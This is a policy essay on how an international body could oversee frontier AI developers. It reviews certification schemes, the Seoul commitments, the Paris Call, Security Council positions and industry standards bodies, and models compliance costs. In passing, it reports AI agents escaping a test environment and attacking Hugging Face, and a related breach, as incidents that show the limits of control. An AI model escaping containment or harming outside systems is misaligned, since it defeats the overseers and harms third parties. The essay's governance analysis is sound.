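AI develops faster than governments usually negotiate. States have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention since 2014, and an expert group has met every year since 2017, but Chesterman reports that they still disagree over what such a weapon is. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. ChatGPT appeared the following year, so legislators had to add rules for models like it, and the Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2026. By comparison, Anthropic went from the first limited release of Mythos to Mythos 5 in about two months.

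Slow negotiation is a bigger problem for a body that governs AI developers than for one that deals with armed groups or factories. A rifle or a vaccine plant changes little in five years, but a treaty that defined dangerous AI models by today's tests could be out of date before enough states had ratified it.

The Security Council can act much faster when its permanent members agree. In 1992 it approved the American-led force for Somalia within days of the proposal. Chesterman argues that major changes to international institutions usually need a crisis. He names the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, as a case where states acted swiftly. The protocol's members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds those who voted against it without ratification. An AI treaty could let its members update technical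 thresholds in the same way, although the United States and China might not accept limits that others could tighten over their objections.

### The comparison by dimension

| Dimension | Armed factions | Companies already overseen | Frontier developers | Effect on a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home state | None in Somalia, weak or hostile elsewhere | Usually cooperative, but some companies can find another | Strong, and able to cut off access to a model | Much easier if the home state agrees, much harder if it objects |
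| Security Council veto | No permanent member shielded the Somali factions | Seldom matters | The United States and China can shield their own developers | Harder to obtain, but harder to cancel once agreed |
| Internal command | Often loose | Firm | Firm over staff and servers, weaker over AI agents | Easier |
| Dependence | Food, weapons and foreign sponsors | Often something the body itself can give or refuse | Chips, power, capital and customers | Easier if governments make supplies conditional on inspection |
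| Competition | The first to disarm is in danger | Rivals often face the same rules | Pausing alone can cost customers and investors | Harder one developer at a time, easier for all at once |
| What inspectors can observe | Fighters and some of their weapons | Factories, accounts and ships | Chips and power use, but not every copy of a model | Harder |
| Newcomers | Factions split | Usually need approval to enter the market | Can catch up within about two years, with open models months behind | Harder |
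| Expertise | Widely available | Shared with regulators | Mostly inside the companies | Harder |
| Speed | Weapons change slowly | Products change slowly | New models every few months | Harder, unless members can update the rules without a new treaty |

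## Proposals and agreements for frontier developers, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several international AI bodies that would place duties on governments and disadvantage those that stay outside. None of these bodies exists. Leaders and companies have so far made only voluntary promises, and a company that refuses to make them or breaks them faces no set penalty.

| Proposal or promise | Who takes on duties | Who checks | Cost of refusing |
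|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries (Trager and colleagues, 2023) | Governments | An international organisation audits each country | Lost exports, and possibly no chips |
| Phased agency with a chip agreement (Belfield, 2025) | Governments | An international agency monitors national regulators | No imports of advanced chips |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies | Each company, which decides whether to involve outsiders | None |
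| Finnish and Norwegian call, September 2026 | Nobody yet | An institution that governments would "explore" | None |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Outsiders working inside the company | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | An outside auditor | None in law |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six or nine governments, and nine or ten companies | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | None |

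### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would set minimum standards for how a country oversees civilian AI, and its auditors would check whether the country's laws and regulators met them. National regulators would inspect the laboratories, including those of new developers, so the auditors would not have to inspect every laboratory themselves.

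Governments would enforce the standards by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop selling that country the specialised chips AI needs. A developer there would lose foreign customers, which would give it a reason to press its government to join.

Trager and colleagues borrowed the idea from aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines but cannot ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates foreign regulators against ICAO's standards, and in May 2021 it downgraded Mexico's regulator. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones. Mexico reformed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023.

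Mexico's airlines badly needed the American market, but in AI the country most likely to refuse an audit is the United States, and few governments could afford to ban American goods made with the help of AI. Governments would also struggle to identify these goods. A customs officer can tell that a chatbot subscription comes from an American developer, but not that an engineer used the chatbot to design a gearbox. Exporters would challenge the bans under world trade law, which has exceptions for security and protecting life, though nobody has tested these exceptions on AI. The plan would work much better on a small country that tried to attract developers with lax rules, provided the large markets had already joined.

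### Four possible institutions and a chip agreement

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues considered which tasks need an international body and outlined four possible institutions. A commission would establish what scientists agree on. A governance organisation would set standards, help governments adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. A partnership with industry would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, and a joint project would research AI safety.

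Only the governance organisation would place duties on governments. Ho and colleagues expected it to struggle to keep up with the technology and to persuade important countries to take part. They also warned that the research project could draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models most needed their work, and that it might not get access to those models.

The UN has since created a body similar to the commission. In August 2025 the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and later appointed 40 experts to it over American objections. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of Ho's co-authors, co-chairs it. The panel assesses existing research and writes an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it, and it has no power to demand a company's records.

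Shortly before the Security Council met in September 2026, the scientific panel published a brief on how OpenAI's agents had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, the panel concluded that the episode offers no guarantee that people can reliably control such programs.

Haydn Belfield, a British researcher, proposed in 2025 to build up control in stages. Governments would first regulate developers at home, for example by requiring approval for training runs above a set amount of computing power. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. A Secure Chips Agreement would enforce this by barring countries without an agency-certified system from importing advanced chips.

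Chips are easier to trace than goods made with AI, but Belfield's penalty has the same weakness as Trager's. Because of American influence over the chip trade, the agreement could discipline almost any country except the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Belfield also suggested that the United States and its allies could train frontier models in a joint project with companies. An international body would then deal with a single developer in those countries, and governments would already be taking part in it.

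### The Finnish and Norwegian call

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published their appeal on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed 22 names that day. They were European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and 21 leaders from 20 countries, including two from Finland. Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were represented. The list did not include the United States, China, France or Britain, but other leaders could still add their names.

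The signatories asked companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their most ambitious request was for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

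Under this design, a dangerous model would trigger a meeting. The leaders did not propose giving the institution power to stop a training run or enter a laboratory, and they did not specify the thresholds or who would measure whether a model had crossed them. If developers did the measuring, the institution would depend on them to report a crossing. The leaders probably kept the wording loose to attract more of their colleagues, and countries with very different views on regulation did sign, though none accepted a new obligation by doing so.

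### Positions in the Security Council

Two days later France, which was president of the Security Council that month, held a ministerial briefing on AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. In the General Assembly that week, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from only five speeches four years earlier.

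To justify a Council discussion of AI, France argued that AI makes expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry more widely available, including to people who would use it to cause harm. If most members accepted that argument, it could also support action under Chapter VII.

France had invited Bengio and three chief executives. All four wanted better reporting of AI incidents, but their other requests differed, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to warn one another. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe.

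Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closer than Altman to proposing rules that an international body could enforce. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the target in July, proposed requiring developers to share the full record of what their agents did. This requirement would have helped Australia check OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach.

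The permanent members of the UN Security Council disagreed about where any rules should come from. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared AI to the atom at the start of the nuclear age and wanted countries to write rules together under the UN. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that governments "cannot outsource to private companies" their duty to protect people. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he also wanted a single set of global principles and standards, which Britain would pursue through the G20, the group of large economies it chairs in 2027.

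Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed all of this. He told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He argued that countries should first build their own expertise, and that bodies like the Council should help them share good practice. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, The Indian Express reported. His argument has some force, because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. But it supports training people before inspections begin rather than rejecting a global scheme altogether, as Kratsios did.

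China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported stronger rules and emergency response mechanisms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also complained about exclusive "small circles" in technology that force countries to choose sides, as etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026) reports. He was evidently referring to American alliances. China therefore favours cooperation through bodies open to all countries, and would be unlikely to accept standards that Western governments had already written with their own companies.

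Russia wanted countries to decide on controls nationally and to keep international dialogue between governments, according to a Chinese report by 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. This would rule out agreements that companies sign alongside governments. At least two of the five countries with a Security Council veto thus preferred national control, for different reasons.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

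The day after the Council meeting, Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House. Axios reported that on 25 September the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Center on International Cooperation describes the result as a narrow deal on AI incidents.

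The AI channel is the only arrangement of that autumn in which both main home states took part, so it may be more useful than its modest content suggests. Governments have used direct lines in crises since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963. The AI channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But each government can pass on only what its developers have told it, and third countries such as Australia are not part of the channel.

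### Promises by companies since Seoul

In May 2024, at an AI summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, as well as companies from the United Arab Emirates, France and South Korea. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI also signed, but DeepSeek did not.

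Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and how the company would keep its models below that level. If the company could not do this, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. As written, this is the strictest promise that developers have made together, though each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has kept to them. It has to explain only "how, if at all," it involves outsiders in the assessment.

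Most signatories met the deadline in some form. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in 2025. All twelve were among the twenty signatories, so the other eight had no policy that METR recognised. The twelve included xAI, which had at first published only a draft for future models. Publishing a framework was the easiest part to check. It is much harder to determine whether a company has correctly judged a risk to be tolerable, and no outside body had the authority to do so.

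Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published details of the model's safety tests only weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The parliamentarians could not take the matter further because the commitments provide for no arbitrator and gave the British and South Korean governments no right to demand the test results.

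Companies can also change their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI added to its framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only under certain conditions, including publicly stating that it was making the change. Even so, OpenAI's commitment now depends partly on how its rivals behave.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate globally. The evaluators were meant to let outsiders see more of what the companies do. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Miliband welcomed the offer at the Security Council and said that both governments and companies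 should follow through on it.

An evaluator inside a company could learn about an unreleased model before anything went wrong, which neither the Seoul commitments nor a test over the internet can guarantee. In the Medicare case, an evaluator might have asked in August why nobody had yet contacted the Australian government. But the company decides whether to let evaluators in and can ask them to leave. Their access may also be incomplete, as at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, where inspectors have been present for years and still cannot enter every room. The pledges would be worth much more if an outside body chose and paid the evaluators, and if they could publish their findings without the company's approval.

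On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the American government's new name for AI. The companies agreed to strengthen internal controls, hire an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" and reported that Trump would name someone to oversee it.

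A financial auditor works to standards that the company did not write, and can be sued and lose its licence if it is careless. An AI auditor would not yet have common standards to work to. The auditors would also report to the company rather than to foreign governments. Still, the accord shows how easily a home state can bring its developers together. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI all signed it for Trump, but none of them signed the declaration that President Emmanuel Macron of France put before AI companies six weeks later.

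### The Paris Call

About 50 participants joined Macron's meeting at the Élysée on 9 November, many by video. It followed up on talks between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian in June. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed together. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the French presidency called it the first declaration to combine companies' commitments to promote a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models.

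Sources differ on who signed the Paris declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists four civil society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI of Japan. ABC Color reports that the same nine states were at the meeting, along with the United States, so the Dutch list may include late signatories or states that attended without signing. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan as an early supporter.

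The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part but did not sign the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that Google, Meta and China did not sign either. The absence of the United States matters most because Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a text that their own government has not accepted. Mistral AI and Cohere signed alongside their home governments, France and Canada. For those two companies, the Paris Call is close to a tripartite agreement but lacks the international body.

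The developers made three main promises. They will disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They will support tests by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They will also install mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including models in training or internal use. The shutdown promise applies at earlier stages of development than the AI Act clearly covers, and it applies to the kind of test from which OpenAI's agents escaped. It cannot apply to copies that other people have downloaded.

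The governments committed to offering whistleblowers secure channels, and recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. All signatories agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating models, to publish test results that are not sensitive in a standard format, and to collect such material in a public repository. If developers did this properly, outsiders could compare one company's results with another's. The signatories plan to build on the work of an existing network of government testing bodies. The United States was a founding member of that network, so it could contribute to the technical work without endorsing the declaration.

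Much of the Paris Call's wording leaves the decision to the developer. It does not specify who judges when an independent test is appropriate, and any testing must be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". The signatories also promise to comply strictly with standards that national authorities have established or recognised. That promise may require little in the United States, where Trump's June order made early government access voluntary.

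The declaration contains no dates or penalties. Signatories did not set a deadline for the common framework or the repository, create a secretariat, or agree when to meet again. On incident reporting, they went only as far as "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Libnanews (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions either. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* adds that no international authority could order a company to suspend a model.

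The official copies of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ slightly. The Élysée and Dutch versions list verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version does not. The difference has little practical effect because no version makes anyone responsible for verification.

Critics focused on this weakness. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, and the companies have not agreed on common limits to risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content but that such promises never work without regulators to follow up on them, "because it hasn't worked before."

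The Seoul record supports him only in part. Twelve companies did publish safety policies, some of which would probably not have appeared without a deadline, and researchers and journalists have used the policies to hold the companies to account. The Paris Call has no deadline, so it will put even less pressure on companies. Mistral AI signed at Seoul but was not among the twelve by METR's count, and it has now signed the Paris Call. The shutdown promise is the most worth watching, because a serious incident, if disclosed, would show whether a company could stop its agents quickly.

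### The G20 and the chip coalition

Britain wants to take up the subject in the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Paris meeting that AI would be at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and he offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors, so it will probably produce another set of principles. Libnanews reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had already stressed after the Paris meeting that countries might supervise models in different ways.

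The American government has meanwhile been building a coalition around AI supplies through Pax Silica, an initiative it began in December 2025 to secure the materials needed for chips and other advanced technology. On 15 November 2026 it signed the initiative's San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

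The signatories call protecting their supply chains a "shared endeavour". The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* lists five working groups, on policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in important industries, supply chain cooperation, secure hubs for supplies, and security and resilience. None of the groups is tasked with inspecting developers, and no signatory agreed to withhold chips from a developer that refuses outside tests.

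Yet Belfield's chip agreement would need many of these governments. Japan and South Korea make essential chips, materials and equipment, and the Netherlands is home to ASML. Taiwan, home to TSMC, was not one of the ten signatories. A future American administration that wanted to make chip sales conditional on inspections could begin with this group. China would almost certainly see the group as one of the small circles that Fu had complained about, and would have little reason to let its inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

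## Should an international body deal with developers directly or through their governments?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although their own government did not. An international body might likewise make agreements with developers without waiting for Washington. It would then have a direct mandate, under which it deals with the companies themselves rather than through a government. The case for a direct mandate has four premises:

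1. Companies make the decisions that matter most for safety.
2. Some home states will not pass international duties on to their developers.
3. Outsiders can get companies to accept duties and keep them.
4. Those duties can last without the home state's support.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false, and a premise can hold for one duty, such as reporting accidents, but not for another, such as admitting inspectors.

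### Who makes the decisions

In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) observed that a few private companies, mostly American, held most of the safety expertise and computing power. They concluded that the UN should build consensus rather than act as a technical regulator, and should submit companies' safety plans to international scrutiny. Even this modest role means dealing with the companies, because they write the plans. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also suggest that an international body would need to deal with developers directly, since the company chose which training runs to stop.

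Yet the American government can overrule its developers, as Anthropic found in June. In December, officials met the six companies that signed the White House accord and agreed deadlines with them. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies will hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. If the government can secure these commitments in one meeting, an international body might do better to negotiate with it than with the developers.

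But the timetable only sets deadlines for the companies to have standards, and the companies will write most of those standards. A government also cannot overrule a decision it does not know about. The premise therefore seems right about daily decisions, such as whether to report an accident or delay a release, although a home state could take over any of them.

### Home states that refuse

President Trump has called worries about AI safety a "hoax", according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that an AI regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China" (Fortune, 2026). Even a duty that a home state has accepted may not outlast an election. A former OECD official recalls in IPS Journal that Trump withdrew the United States from a 2021 agreement on a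 15 per cent minimum corporate tax as soon as he returned to office.

The same example shows that American policy can change quickly, perhaps sooner than governments could set up a new international body. Stricter rules have some support in Washington. The White House had drafted an order to create a regulator run jointly with industry, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. Amodei has asked for compulsory tests for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). An international body that signed agreements with American companies in the meantime could antagonise a government that was about to change its policy.

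*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) argues that waiting for every state to agree would mean paralysis. Chesterman and Hall want willing states, scientists, civil society groups and responsible companies to start an international AI agency, which the United States and China could join later. The agency would support common standards for testing and incident reporting but would not license every model. Starting early carries little risk, since a later American administration could take over this work without having to undo anything. The case for starting without a developer's home government is weaker for duties which that government strongly opposes.

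### What would make a company comply

Companies endorse principles that require nothing of them more readily than duties that are hard to keep. On 4 December 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia attended the Buckingham Palace launch of the Dumfries House Principles for AI, which King Charles had promoted. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

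A developer that considers only money complies when compliance costs less than the expected loss from a breach, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the loss that follows. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $60 billion, compliance costs $2 billion a year, and a breach has a 50 per cent chance of detection. A fine of 3 per cent of revenue, the AI Act's ceiling for a company of that size, would be $1.8 billion. The expected loss would be $0.9 billion, so a breach would be cheaper than compliance. If the company instead lost a market worth 20 per cent of its revenue, or $12 billion, the expected loss would be $6 billion, three times the cost of compliance.

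Better detection would not make this fine sufficient, because even a company that was certain to be caught would save $0.2 billion by breaking the rule. With the market at stake, the company should comply whenever the chance of detection is above one in six. But the second result depends on how much the market is really worth to the company and whether governments would really close it:

| What follows detection | Average loss if detected | Expected loss at a 50% chance of detection | Cheaper to comply at $2 billion? |
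|---|---|---|---|
| A 3% fine | $1.8 billion | $0.9 billion | No |
| Loss of a market worth 20% of revenue | $12 billion | $6 billion | Yes |
| Loss of the same market, counting only profit at a 30% margin | $3.6 billion | $1.8 billion | No |
| Loss of the same revenue, but governments act on only one breach in four | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | No |
| A 3% fine and the loss of legal protection worth $3 billion | $4.8 billion | $2.4 billion | Yes |

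The last row adapts an idea from Ball (2025). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes rewarding developers that meet safety standards with protection from some lawsuits. A reward can work like a penalty because the company loses it when it breaks the rules. It also gives the company a reason to sign, which a fine does not.

An international body would still rely on governments, because it cannot close a market or block lawsuits itself, but those governments need not include the developer's home state. The countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian call include several large markets, and The National reports that Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing". Excluding a developer would deprive these countries' own citizens of a product, and Washington might retaliate. Developers would therefore watch closely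 how the coalition responded to the first breach.

### Duties without the home state's support

The precedents for the fourth premise are discouraging. Intelsat cut its overseer's budget, and the American regulator declined to settle the dispute. The UN left Mali when the government told it to, although the former rebels wanted it to stay. A home state could just as easily end most inspections of a developer by refusing visas or treating access to a model as an export.

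A home state may still tolerate an agreement it does not support. The American government did not stop Anthropic and OpenAI from signing the Paris Call. According to Business Today, Altman told his staff that an industry standards body would have to form without relying on the American government to lead. A developer needs no visa or new law to notify a foreign ministry of an accident or to let foreign testers use a model over the internet. But foreign inspectors cannot work on site with legal immunity unless both governments help.

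Tolerance can end after one embarrassing report, so this is the weakest of the four premises. Tolerance may be enough for accident reports and remote tests, because an arrangement that lasted only three years would still give other governments three years of warnings. It is not enough for a limit on how capable models may become, because a developer would lose sales by respecting the limit and its government could release it from the promise at any time.

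### Private bodies that work across borders

The international body could be private. Ball sees no current path to global governance of advanced AI, but argues that "private governance organizations operate more readily across international lines than do governments". Under his proposal, a legislature would set up a commission to license several private regulators. A developer could choose one, which would audit the developer every year against published standards. In return, victims could not sue the developer when a customer misused its model. The protection would not cover reckless or deceitful conduct by the developer, or harm that its own agents caused after escaping from a test.

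Developers might all choose the most lenient regulator. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer that regulator had certified. Careful developers would therefore want to avoid a regulator that also certifies careless ones.

Private bodies can spread standards abroad more easily than the penalties and rewards that back them. A private organisation can open a foreign office without a treaty, and Geneva Call signs deeds with armed groups without needing a government's permission. But in Ball's plan a legislature grants the reward, which is protection from lawsuits, so an American certificate would protect a developer from lawsuits in Germany only if German law recognised it.

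Developers are already planning a body that would deal with them directly. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says that it would set standards for tests and incident reports and certify auditors, but that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. The companies modelled it on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. However, federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA and a government agency supervises it, while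 the AI body would have neither compulsory membership nor government supervision.

### Legitimacy, capture and the incentive to legislate

Nobody elected the heads of AI companies, and a mandate to deal with them directly would give them a status close to that of governments. Chesterman and Hall accept that companies should be heard but argue that they "should not set the terms on which humanity is governed". They prefer the UN because every country has a seat there. An international body can maintain this distinction through a contract that gives a company duties but no vote on the rules, and that states that the company's legal status is unchanged. Working only through home states has a similar defect, since voters in Kenya or Australia have no more say over the American government than over OpenAI.

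An overseer that regularly meets the same few companies may also come to share their views, especially if it depends on them for money and staff. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off the board and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. These rules would make recruitment harder because most experts in the field work for developers. National regulators can also come to share companies' views, so this risk is more a reason for safeguards than for working through governments.

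Home states may treat a company's international promises as an excuse not to legislate. 李 reports that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. But such standards could also give legislators a starting point. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) describes industry standards as a basis for both domestic regulation and international governance. An agreement that automatically gave way to any national law at least as strict could reduce the risk that states fail to legislate.

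### Competition law

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow government waiver, and the plaintiffs present this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

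Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing exemptions only partly protect such agreements. They may not be safe in Europe either. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* recalls that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they had worked together on cleaner engines and agreed not to do better than the law required.

American officials are less worried about developers cooperating on safety than about a joint slowdown. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new rivals. But the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy that lets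 companies share technical information about cyber threats, as opposed to prices, output or strategic plans. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help.

Developers could probably share accident reports and testing methods through an international body, but a joint limit on training would carry much more legal risk unless a government imposed it. The plaintiffs in California stress that no agency had compelled the companies to slow down, so a developer's home government could remove much of that risk by writing the limit into law.

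### A tripartite agreement and a developers' council

According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the Paris Call acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. They could work together in at least two ways. A tripartite agreement would make up for developers' lack of sovereign authority, and a common council for their lack of a single representative.

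The international body would sign a three-way agreement with each developer and its home state, similar to the way a state sponsors a seabed contractor. The developer would report serious incidents within a fixed number of hours, preserve its agents' logs and let testers examine its most capable models, including those it used only internally. The home state would issue visas, grant the testers immunity, approve any exports involved and make the developer's promises enforceable in its courts. Governments would fund the international body, which would protect trade secrets and answer to an independent complaints panel. Governments with large markets could also require developers to hold a certificate that the body renewed every year, so a developer that broke its promises could lose access to those markets.

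A developers' council would give one seat to each company whose models passed a capability threshold. The international body would set the threshold, since companies could otherwise define it to exclude rivals or spare themselves. Members would authorise the council to accept testing methods and reporting rules on their behalf. If they missed a deadline for agreement, the head of the international body would decide, so no single company would have a veto. The deadlock rule on Cambodia's council denied its parties a veto in the same way. Members would not discuss prices, release dates or the size of training runs. The council could start work before any home state agreed, but it could not issue a visa or bind a company that stayed out.

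### Hard cases

If a home state forbade its developers to cooperate, neither a tripartite agreement nor the council could preserve access to their laboratories, though a tripartite agreement might slow the ban down. If the state had signed one, the other parties could insist on a notice period, perhaps a year, and object publicly if the state ignored it, but they could not compel access. If it had never signed, the council would lose all its members from that country, and without its American members it would represent few leading developers. The international body would have to rely on former employees, victims' logs and models already on sale.

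A refusal by one leading developer is easier to handle. If its home state had agreed to bind all its developers, the state could apply its law to the one that objected. If the home state left the choice to each company, the others could still sign, though they might want to suspend the most expensive duties while a close rival stayed out. The council could also continue, but its members should not punish the outsider, because a joint boycott of a competitor would invite another antitrust suit. Governments could require the annual certificate instead. Detection would be certain because the refusal would be public, so the developer in the earlier calculation would lose $12 billion in revenue, or $3.6 billion in profit at a 30 per cent margin, to avoid a cost of $2 billion.

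A developer that has signed might move to a state that has made no commitments. The tripartite agreement could require the new home state to sign before the developer transfers any model weights, and the old home state could enforce this through export controls while the weights are still on its territory. The developer would keep its council membership after moving, though the new government could forbid it to take part.

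If a developer's own government took it over, the international body would gain a counterpart that could issue visas and answer for breaches. But that government would probably claim an exemption for military work, like the one in the Euratom Treaty, and might plead immunity if anyone sued over the developer's earlier promises. Under a tripartite agreement, the government would at least have made promises of its own. Private companies on the council would be sharing accident reports with a laboratory run by a government, possibly a foreign one, so the developer's seat should lapse until the members agree on new terms.

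The release of a capable open-weight model is the hardest to deal with afterwards, because nobody can recall the copies. Under a tripartite agreement, testers could examine the model first, and the home state could delay publication if its law allowed. The council could require its members to undergo the same tests, but many publishers of open models might not be members. 李 reports that the planned standards authority does not expect to assess Meta or many open-source developers in its first round, though it might if their models reached the threshold. Ball suggests that open models could have their own private regulator and standards.

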